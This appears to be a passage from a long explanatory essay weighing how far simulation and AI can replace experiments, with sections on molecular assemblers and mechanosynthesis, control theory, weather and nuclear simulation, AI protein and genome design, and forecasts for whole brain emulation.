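The engineer Eric Drexler proposed such a machine in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. His "molecular assemblers" would build almost anything by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right positions. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued that assemblers were physically impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters in which the two men debated the question.

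Smalley wrote in 2001 that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release the atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes (the structures in cells that build proteins) position molecules without them, because atoms in a molecule stay attached to their neighbours.

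Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from. He argued that known enzymes work in water, so they can't build anything that water would damage, or make crystals of silicon or steel. Drexler answered that his "nanofactories" would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning arms would bring molecules together in a planned order, a method he calls mechanosynthesis. He said that keeping molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions, and that each device could carry out about a million steps per second as reliably as a computer switches bits.

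Smalley's best point, in his last letter, was that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He thought only "a very, very short list" of reactions could work reliably this way. Neither man could settle this by argument, because it depends on how particular molecules behave. Deutsch uses molecular assemblers as an example of a dispute that people have argued more from intuition than from fundamental theory.

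In 2006, a review by the US National Academies also called for experiments toward molecular manufacturing. The review found it very difficult to predict how reliable such systems would be, according to the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. The institute, which Drexler co-founded, welcomed the call.

### What mechanosynthesis can do now

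The most direct tests come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa whose researchers include Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, two long-standing supporters of Drexler's idea. They use an unusual version of the scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally moves a sharp metal tip over a flat surface and detects atoms by the tiny current between the two. In the company's version, tall molecules standing on a surface act as the tips, and the flat end of a silicon chip moves above them. The molecules can also add atoms to the chip or remove them. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) describes using the molecules to remove single hydrogen atoms.

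In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) went on to add carbon. Each of their molecules carried a pair of carbon atoms capped with iodine. Working in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero, they first stripped two hydrogen atoms from the chip to create a reactive spot, then used a voltage to knock the iodine off a molecule. They moved the chip closer in steps of 0.05 nanometres until the carbon bonded to it, then pulled away, leaving the pair on the chip.

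The team placed nine pairs, or 18 atoms, in the shape of an X. They also added a second pair to one already on the chip, forming a four-carbon structure that nobody had reported before. To build two of these side by side takes four steps, which succeeded in 184 of 197, 71 of 73, 45 of 49 and 27 of 32 attempts. The chance of completing all four without a mistake is therefore

0.934 × 0.973 × 0.918 × 0.844 ≈ 70%

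At the best of these rates, 97% per step, a structure that took 100 steps would come out perfect about 5% of the time. Ribosomes, which work in warm water, are far more accurate, making roughly one mistake in several thousand amino acids.

In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same molecule on bare silicon. When they pulled away, either of two bonds could break, and the calculated strengths of those bonds differed by only about half a percent, which was too close to predict which would break. In the experiments, the molecule left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts, and in many of the others it pulled out a silicon atom instead.

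Blue and colleagues then redesigned the molecule to remove silicon every time. They shortened its legs and replaced its germanium atom with carbon, which calculations suggested would hold the carbon pair more tightly. The new version removed silicon in all 163 attempts. The calculations had pointed to a good design, but it took experiments to show how well it worked. Even after 163 successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be almost 2%, which is far too high for building anything large.

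These results refute the strongest version of Smalley's objection, because they show that simple mechanical motion can reliably produce a chosen reaction without water or an enzyme. His phrase "very, very short list" still fairly describes the reactions that work. Drexler's nanofactories remain a long way off. At a million atoms per second, a single device would need 1.6 billion years to assemble one gram of carbon, so a useful factory would need an enormous number of devices, and they would have to build one another. Nothing the company has done so far could rearrange the atoms in a living brain, because its reactions took place in a vacuum near absolute zero, where a brain can't survive.

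### Prediction and control

Control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and thermostats, explains why someone can predict a system without being able to change it. Let x be a list of n numbers that describes the system's state, u the pushes an operator can give it, and y the measurements the operator can take. In the simplest case,

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t),  y(t) = Cx(t)

The table of numbers A says how the state changes by itself, B says which parts of it the pushes affect, and C says which parts the instruments show. In 1960, the engineer Rudolf Kalman defined two properties of such a system. It is observable if the measurements, taken over time, are enough to work out its full state. It is controllable if some series of pushes can move it from any state to any other. To test for controllability, engineers calculate

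B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B

These show where a push first acts and where its effects have spread after each further step. If together they reach all n independent directions in which the state can change, the system is controllable. The test for observability uses A and C in much the same way and doesn't involve B.

Astronomers can observe Halley's comet and predict its return decades ahead, but nobody can push it hard enough to change its orbit noticeably. A better simulation of the comet would help astronomers understand how it moves and learn more from their measurements, but it wouldn't give anyone more power to move it.

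Control is also possible without much prediction. A thermostat keeps a room warm without a weather forecast, because it measures the temperature and reacts. Doctors reduce the tremors of Parkinson's disease by stimulating parts of the brain with electrodes, although researchers still disagree about why this works.

Knowing how a system is connected can still help people find where to intervene. In 2017, Yan and colleagues treated the worm *C. elegans* as a system of this kind, with its wiring map as A and touch as the input. Using only this map and a very simple model, they calculated which neurons the worm needs to control its muscles. One was PDB, whose function nobody knew. When they destroyed it with a laser, the worms moved differently.

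### Weather

A six-day weather forecast is now about as good as a five-day forecast was ten years ago, and forecasts have improved at roughly that rate since the 1980s. But people's ability to control the weather has barely improved. The best evidence that they can change it at all comes from cloud seeding, in which aircraft release silver iodide to help ice form. In January 2017, researchers in Idaho tracked three seeded clouds by radar and estimated that seeding produced snow containing about 700,000 cubic metres of water. Seeding works only in clouds that already contain very cold liquid water.

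Storms are much harder to change, largely because of their energy. Condensing water vapour in an average hurricane releases heat at about 6 × 10¹⁴ watts, roughly 30 times the rate at which humanity uses energy. From 1962 to 1983, a US government project called Stormfury tried to weaken hurricanes by seeding them. Winds dropped by 10 to 30% on four of the eight days of seeding. Researchers later found that hurricanes often weaken like this on their own. Without a forecast that could accurately predict what a storm would have done unseeded, they couldn't tell whether seeding had any effect.

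Chaos could in theory make control easier, because a small push can have a large effect later. In 1990, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed that tiny, well-timed adjustments can hold some chaotic systems in a steady pattern. The meteorologist Ross Hoffman later proposed steering storms in a similar way. An operator would have to know the atmosphere's current state very precisely, predict the effect of each push, and be able to deliver the pushes. Better simulation would help a great deal with this kind of control, but nobody has yet steered a storm this way.

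### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

Nuclear weapons are probably the best example of simulation replacing experiments. After the United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, its weapons laboratories began using supercomputers to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. The directors of the three laboratories report every year on whether the country needs to test again.

The simulations depend on data from many experiments. The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, 24 of them jointly with Britain, and programmers check their models against the results. Older programs also contained factors that designers adjusted until the output matched the tests. The laboratories still do experiments, such as taking X-ray images of imploding dummy warheads and compressing plutonium without setting off a self-sustaining chain reaction. The programs divide the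 weapon into small regions rather than following individual atoms, and use measured properties of the materials to calculate how pressure, temperature and radiation change in each region.

Simulation works well here because the questions are mostly about small changes to designs already tested. It was much less reliable for the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser in California that compresses capsules of hydrogen until they fuse. Simulations suggested that the facility would soon get more energy from fusion than the laser delivered, but a campaign to do this failed in 2012. Researchers succeeded in December 2022, after ten more years of experiments and design changes.

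A simulation can also leave out something nobody knew was important. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American bomb test in 1954. The designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb, lithium-7, would have no effect. A faster computer working from the same assumption would have given the same wrong answer. Fallout from the test killed several people (the exact number is disputed) and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation.

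Nobody has an archive like this for brains or bodies. Clinical trials and animal experiments provide a lot of data, but the people and animals in them differ from one another far more than two warheads of the same design do.

### Rewriting living things

Biologists can already change living things by editing their DNA. The gene-editing tool CRISPR uses a short piece of RNA to guide a protein that cuts a cell's DNA at a chosen place. Casgevy, a treatment for sickle cell disease that British regulators approved in 2023, uses CRISPR to switch a patient's blood cells back to making a form of haemoglobin normally found before birth. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene editor they had designed, tested and manufactured for his rare mutation in about six months.

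Researchers have also started designing proteins and genomes with AI. RFdiffusion (2023) and BindCraft (2025) are programs that design new proteins to attach to a chosen target, such as part of a virus. Later in 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used Evo, an AI model trained on DNA sequences, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They based the designs on ΦX174, a well-studied virus with only 11 genes.

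| Change or design | What counted as success | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Casgevy | No severe pain crisis for at least a year | 29 of 31 patients |
| RFdiffusion proteins | Attaches to the target | 19% of designs |
| BindCraft proteins | Attaches to the target | 46% on average, from 10 to 100% depending on the target |
| Evo virus genomes | Produces a virus that can infect and multiply | 16 of 285 genomes built |

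The success rates for proteins are far higher than those of earlier methods, which were often well below 1%. But besides attaching to its target, a medicine must reach the right tissue, last long enough and be safe. Roughly nine in ten drug candidates that enter human trials never reach the market. The new viruses all resemble known ones, and even a simple bacterium such as JCVI-syn3A has a genome 100 times as long as theirs. Nielsen has found experts sharply divided over whether AI will be able to design much larger biological systems, and he doesn't expect artificial cells from scratch soon.

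None of these achievements needed an atom-by-atom simulation of a cell or a body. Researchers discovered CRISPR by studying how bacteria defend themselves against viruses. RFdiffusion and BindCraft rely on neural networks trained on measured protein structures, and Evo works only with DNA sequences. Some newer protein-design programs specify where every atom should go, but they don't calculate how the atoms move. Biologists sometimes use molecular dynamics to check whether a design looks stable before they make it, but these simulations cover only one protein or a small group of proteins at a time.

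These methods depend heavily on examples. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data as a safety measure. Nielsen reports that, as a result, it performs extremely poorly when asked to write viruses that infect humans. In principle, an atomic simulation wouldn't have this gap, because the same physics applies to every organism. But simulating even one virus entering one cell would be far beyond any existing computer.

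### How far intelligence can replace experiments

A superintelligent AI might need far fewer experiments than people do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, made an extreme version of this argument in 2008. He said that people extract only a small part of the information in their data, and claimed that an ideal reasoner watching a film of a falling apple would be considering Einstein's theory of gravity by the third frame.

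Science offers some support for this. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, notes in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that biologists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He thinks a few such discoveries drive much of the progress in biology, and that more intelligence could greatly speed them up.

Information theory gives a rough idea of how much better reasoning could help. Suppose that exactly one of N equally likely explanations is true, and each experiment gives a yes-or-no answer. However cleverly someone chooses the experiments, they will need on average about

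log₂ N

of them. For a million explanations, that is 20. Testing the explanations one at a time would take about 500,000 experiments on average, so good reasoning could reduce the work 25,000-fold. Someone who already understood the subject might rule out most of the million explanations before starting and need even fewer.

But the number reaches zero only if existing knowledge already settles the question, and some facts don't follow from anything known. Reasoning about biology can't reveal, for example, which of two common versions of a gene a particular patient carries. The strengths of the synapses in someone's brain pose the same problem on a much larger scale. With 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, recording only whether each is strong or weak takes 200 trillion yes-or-no answers, or fewer if some can be worked out from the others.

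Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that scientists can't deduce everything from first principles, because much depends on facts that someone has to observe, sometimes over long periods. He expects superintelligent AI to remove many of today's bottlenecks, partly because robots could collect data faster and on a larger scale, but he thinks new ones would then appear.

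Amodei largely agrees. He lists the speed of the outside world and missing data among the limits on what intelligence can do. Cells and animals, for example, grow at their own pace however clever the experimenter is. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits, such as replacing animal experiments with better laboratory tests, and predicts that it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. That still allows years for experiments and clinical trials.

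Ageing research is probably the hardest to speed up. To find out directly whether a treatment given at 50 helps people live past 90, researchers have to wait 40 years. They could avoid the wait with a blood test that shows within months whether someone will live longer. But to trust the test, they would need evidence that changing its result changes how long people live, and some of that evidence might take decades to collect.

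## Forecasts and expert surveys

Between August and October 2024, 312 neuroscientists answered a survey about how brains store memories and when anyone will emulate a whole brain. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, describe two groups of respondents. One consisted of 33 researchers who had published on the physical traces of memory, and the other of 279 people with work in the programme of COSYNE, a conference on computational neuroscience. The survey defined an emulation strictly, as a digital copy that works internally like the original brain and behaves indistinguishably from it. These were the median answers:

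| Animal | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The later dates are imprecise because respondents chose from a list of years that rose in steps of ten to 2095, then jumped to 2125, 2150 and 2200, and ended with "never". Someone who expected a human emulation in 2112 and someone who expected it in 2137 would both have picked 2125.

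The answers are also hard to reconcile. The median respondent was 90% confident that a human emulation will exist by 2200. But respondents gave a median probability of 62% that a complete map of an animal's brain, plus detailed recordings of its cells, would be enough even in theory for an emulation that kept the animal's long-term memories. The median fell to 40% if the recordings came from other animals. Some respondents may have had other methods in mind, but many probably used a looser standard for what counts as an emulation when they gave dates.

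Respondents disagreed widely about whether anyone could ever read a memory from a preserved brain, with probability estimates clustering around 10% and 75%. Their guesses about their colleagues' answers closely matched their own, so many may not have realised how divided the field is. Most thought that reading a memory wouldn't require atomic detail, though most also thought it would require locating at least some individual molecules.

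Only 12% of the memory researchers and 7% of the COSYNE group replied. This is less of a concern because the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which gave enthusiasts for emulation no special reason to take part. A bigger problem is that knowing a lot about neurons doesn't make someone good at predicting technology decades ahead. Such predictions can be unstable even among AI researchers. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, they gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved to 2047, but it was 2116 when they were asked about automating every occupation instead.

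The neuroscience survey is therefore good evidence that most respondents consider human emulation possible and don't expect to see it themselves, but weak evidence that it will arrive in any particular year.

### Forecasts from people who work on emulation

Researchers closer to the work give earlier dates. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of Zanichelli and colleagues' report, suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons "could arrive within the decade" and puts the cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

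Max Schons, who led the report, gives more specific forecasts in an essay for Asimov Press. He expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a young fish within three to eight years, or by about 2034. If that works, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, at ten times the cost. That would put a human emulation in the late 2090s at the latest.

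The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) also gives three to eight years for the fly and the fish, and "a few decades" for a human. The article is about the same report, which the institute's Anton Arkhipov co-wrote, so it is not independent support.

The gap between Schons and the survey is partly due to different definitions of emulation. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many people, which would produce a generic human brain without any particular person's memories, whereas the survey question was about a copy of one brain.

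In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons writes that recording a whole mouse brain may not happen until late this century, "if at all". His forecast of a mouse emulation in the 2030s also depends on inferring how most of the neurons behave from their structure and molecules alone, which nobody has shown to work in a mammal.

Forecasts for mapping the mouse brain's wiring also differ. The McGovern Institute reports an estimate of another 10 to 15 years, while Schons thinks recent advances have made a map possible in about five.

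### A date for one simulated cell

White, whose calculation for a human cell appears earlier, extended two separate trends: the number of atoms in the largest simulations and the time that the longest simulations cover. He concluded that somebody could simulate one day of a human cell's activity in 2074.

Extending the trends in size and duration separately gives too early a date, because following more atoms limits how long a computer can follow them, and the two records come from different simulations. The billion-atom droplet simulation covered half a microsecond, while the first millisecond run followed only 18,000 atoms. Measured in atoms multiplied by seconds, White's cell is about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ times as demanding as the droplet. Closing that gap by 2074 would require this measure to grow 2.2-fold every year for 48 years.

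Growth in the duration of protein simulations has probably already fallen below its earlier trend. The first simulation, in 1977, covered about nine picoseconds. By 2010, simulations had reached a millisecond, which means duration had grown about 1.75-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach about eight seconds by 2026. Anton 3, a specialised machine from 2021 that is among the fastest for this work, simulates roughly 200 microseconds of a small protein's motion per day. In a whole year it could cover about 0.07 seconds, a hundredth of the duration projected from the trend. Each time step depends on the one before, so adding chips helps much less with duration than with size.

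White's own energy estimate, many times the power the whole world uses, also counts against the date.

### How earlier predictions turned out

Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project, was cautious at first. In 2006 he said the project was "probably going to outlive all of us", according to Boston University's *Mind over matter*. But three years later he said that building a human brain was possible and that "we can do it in 10 years", according to Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*. He made this promise in a lecture, and it "traveled around the world", according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*.

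No one had simulated a human brain when the ten years ended in 2019. Blue Brain's 2024 model has 4.2 million rat neurons, about one for every 20,000 neurons in a human brain, and the Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without a neuron-by-neuron simulation. Markram's earlier guess looks much more accurate than his later one.

Sandberg and Bostrom did better with a narrower forecast. For each level of detail in their 2008 roadmap, they estimated when a given budget would buy a fast enough computer. Their optimistic estimates used trends in supercomputers, and their cautious ones used trends in ordinary computers. They thought simulating a human brain with simple spiking neurons would require 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. On the cautious trend, a billion-dollar project could buy a computer that fast by about 2023. In 2022 the American supercomputer Frontier, which cost about $600 million, became the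 first to officially pass that speed.

The optimistic trend overestimated progress. It implied that a billion dollars would buy the same speed in 2008, the year the roadmap came out, but the fastest supercomputer at the time was about a thousand times too slow. It also implied that a million dollars would be enough by 2019. A million dollars now buys about 33 H100 chips, which together perform roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations per second. That is still hundreds of times too slow, but close to the cautious trend's prediction for 2026.

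Computing speed could be forecast well, but that was not enough to predict when an emulation would exist. The hardware for spiking neurons arrived on time, but the measurements needed to set up a particular brain were not available by then. Sandberg and Bostrom's broader conclusion is still open. They thought that if models with ion channels are detailed enough, emulation should be possible before mid-century for humans and one to two decades earlier for simple mammals.

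Ray Kurzweil's dates are harder to score. In *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, O'Keefe (2013) asked him when someone would build a functioning artificial brain. He said 2029, and that he had always given that year. He meant a machine with human abilities, including humour and emotional intelligence, which doesn't have to be a copy of anyone. Language models have come much closer to this than any brain model has, so his date could be right even if nobody has reverse-engineered the brain by then.

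Kurzweil's predictions about the brain itself look less likely. In the same interview, he expected that in the 2030s computers the size of blood cells inside people's brains would connect those brains to the cloud. Neuralink's implant, one of the most advanced today, is about as wide as a large coin, and surgeons have to open the skull to fit it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he called the end of the 2030s a conservative date for uploading a person.

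In March 2026, The Decoder reported that Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Gizmodo's *Could this AI simulated brain lead to human mind uploading?* called this "an ambitious timeline, to put it mildly", because researchers had taken nine years to map part of one mouse's visual system.

The imaging alone makes the plan doubtful. At the speeds Zanichelli and colleagues give, scanning a mouse brain in one year would take about 80 of the fastest electron microscopes, and software would still have to trace 70 million neurons. Eon could meet the deadline more easily with a model that fills in the wiring from statistics, as the Fugaku simulation of the mouse cortex did, but that model would not copy any particular mouse's brain. The Carboncopies Foundation argues in *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*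 that claims like Eon's need careful definitions and agreed tests of success. Without them, people could still disagree in March 2028 about whether Eon had kept its promise.

### When computing would match one brain

Growth in AI computing is the steepest trend that could bear on an atomic simulation. The world's AI chips can perform about 9 × 10²² operations per second, and simulating every atom in a brain in real time would take about 3.5 × 10⁴⁵. If the total kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the time needed to catch up would be

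ln(3.5 × 10⁴⁵ ÷ 9 × 10²²) ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 57 years

That gives a date of about 2083, if every AI chip in the world worked on one brain and the steps didn't have to run in order.

The trend can't last that long, because the chips would run out of energy first. Humanity uses about 1.6 × 10¹³ watts on average. Multiplying this by a chip's efficiency gives the most computing the world's current energy use could support. The table shows when 2.5-fold growth would reach that limit for three levels of efficiency, all far better than today's.

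| Efficiency of every AI chip | FLOP per joule | Growth uses all the world's energy by | Computing still too slow for one brain by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated limit of current chip technology | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 2038 | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| White's imagined hardware | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 2044 | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Landauer limit for 8-bit operations | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 2051 | 7 × 10¹² |

Even in the last case, the trend ends more than 30 years before computers could simulate a brain. Continuing it until 2083 would take about a third of the Sun's power output. Reversible computers could avoid the Landauer limit, but only by running too slowly for a real-time simulation.

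Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap similarly extrapolates that, if chips keep improving at the same rate, a million dollars would buy a computer that could track every molecule in a brain by 2111 or 2201 at the earliest. At the 8-bit Landauer limit, that computer would draw about 20 billion times as much power as humanity uses now. The roadmap presents these years as what the trend implies, but the trend can't continue that far because of the power required.

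The same growth rate gives much more useful forecasts for coarser emulations. The world's AI chips combined are already fast enough to run the roadmap's emulation of a human brain with ion channels. If their total speed grows 2.5-fold a year, they will be fast enough to include the chemistry inside each compartment in about 2031.

### How much AI could speed this up

AI is quickly getting better at long technical tasks. The research organisation METR tests AI models on tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's length by how long a skilled person would take. The length of task that models complete half the time has been doubling within months.

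That evidence comes mostly from software, where an experiment is usually a program someone can rerun the same afternoon. Some parts of brain emulation are similar. In 2022, tracing the neurons in a scan of a mouse brain would have taken 1,000 graphics chips 226 years, according to Schons's guide, and better algorithms and chips have since cut that to one or two years. AI can also write simulation code and search for settings that make a model match recordings. But when many different settings match the same recordings equally well, a faster search doesn't help much, and researchers need new experiments.

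Those experiments involve tissue. Technicians have to fix, stain, slice and photograph a brain, and the chemicals take time to soak in no matter how clever the person or program in charge is. Human neurons grown from stem cells need weeks or months to mature. To check whether an emulated mouse still learns like a real one after a month, researchers have to watch real mice for a month.

A simple formula shows how much these delays matter. If a share w of a project's time goes on steps that AI can't shorten, and AI makes everything else s times faster, the whole project speeds up by

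1 ÷ (w + (1 − w)/s)

A 2023 Wellcome Trust report, described in Schons's Asimov Press essay, estimated that mapping a mouse brain could take up to 17 years, including about five years of imaging with 20 microscopes. If AI made everything else instant, the project would still take about five years, making it only 3.4 times faster. Using 100 microscopes would cut the imaging to one year. AI might therefore help such a project most by persuading someone to fund more microscopes or by designing much faster ones.

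Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply through a process with dozens of interdependent steps. He adds that some of the skills take years of laboratory practice to learn. Robots could eventually take over much of this work, but somebody would have to build them and test them on real tissue.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that, without AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, human brain emulation will arrive in the mid-2040s at the earliest. It adds that such dates usually refer to running a brain for a few seconds. If such AI is developed, emulation might follow within several years but probably not within months, because preparing and scanning a human brain, testing the method on mice and learning how neurons change would each take months.

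Dario Amodei expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, but thinks uploading will probably take longer. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he calls it "almost certainly possible in principle" but expects technical and social obstacles to delay it. Without that tenfold speedup, uploading would probably be more than half a century away, which roughly agrees with the neuroscientists' median. His general reason, given in a footnote quoted in LessWrong's *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, is that "non-intelligence factors" will eventually limit AI's effect on science, even though he expects AI to help build better AI.

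The disagreement is therefore mostly about how quickly laboratories can build instruments and collect data once AI no longer depends on people for ideas. No one has measured that yet. The closest evidence is the sharp drop in tracing time, but tracing is one of the few steps done entirely on a computer.

### Milestones with and without a trend

The cost of mapping a neuron's wiring fell 165-fold in roughly 39 years, from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on small animals. At that rate, it would reach $10 in about 2043, which would bring the cost of a mouse map below $1 billion. It would reach one cent in about 2095, when a human map would cost about $1 billion.

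The 2025 report's summary instead projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, roughly 30 years ahead of the long-term trend. That projection depends on software taking over nearly all the proofreading. Google's PATHFINDER makes this plausible, but the $100 figure comes from small animals, and mouse neurons are much harder to trace.

Schons estimates that the best methods for recording neurons collected about a thousand measurements per second in the 1980s and collect about a million now. Measuring every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements per second for a mouse and 17 trillion for a human. If the rate keeps growing a thousandfold every 40 years, recordings would cover a whole mouse brain around 2080 and a whole human brain around 2120. But the physical limits on recording from living tissue may end this growth before then.

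| Milestone | What a trend gives | Main reason to doubt it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wiring map of a mouse for under $1 billion | About 2043, or around 2030 if software does the proofreading | Mouse neurons are hard to trace |
| Wiring map of a human for $1 billion | About 2095 | Imaging is expensive even with perfect software |
| Recording every neuron in a mouse | About 2080 | Light and heat limit current methods |
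| Computing for a human brain with ion channels | Already available in total | Memory and links between chips are slower than the processors |
| Atomic simulation of a human brain | About 2083 | Energy runs out decades earlier |
| Faithful emulation of any animal | No trend | Nobody has made one |
| Full understanding of a brain | No trend | No agreed way to measure progress |
| Control over matter in general | No trend | Progress in one material says little about others |

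Forecasts for a faithful emulation are judgements about how several trends will combine and how much detail will be enough. Schons's date for a fly or a fish is the most useful because it is the earliest and because researchers could test the result against living animals. If nobody has emulated either by 2034, his dates for a mouse and a human will have to be later too.
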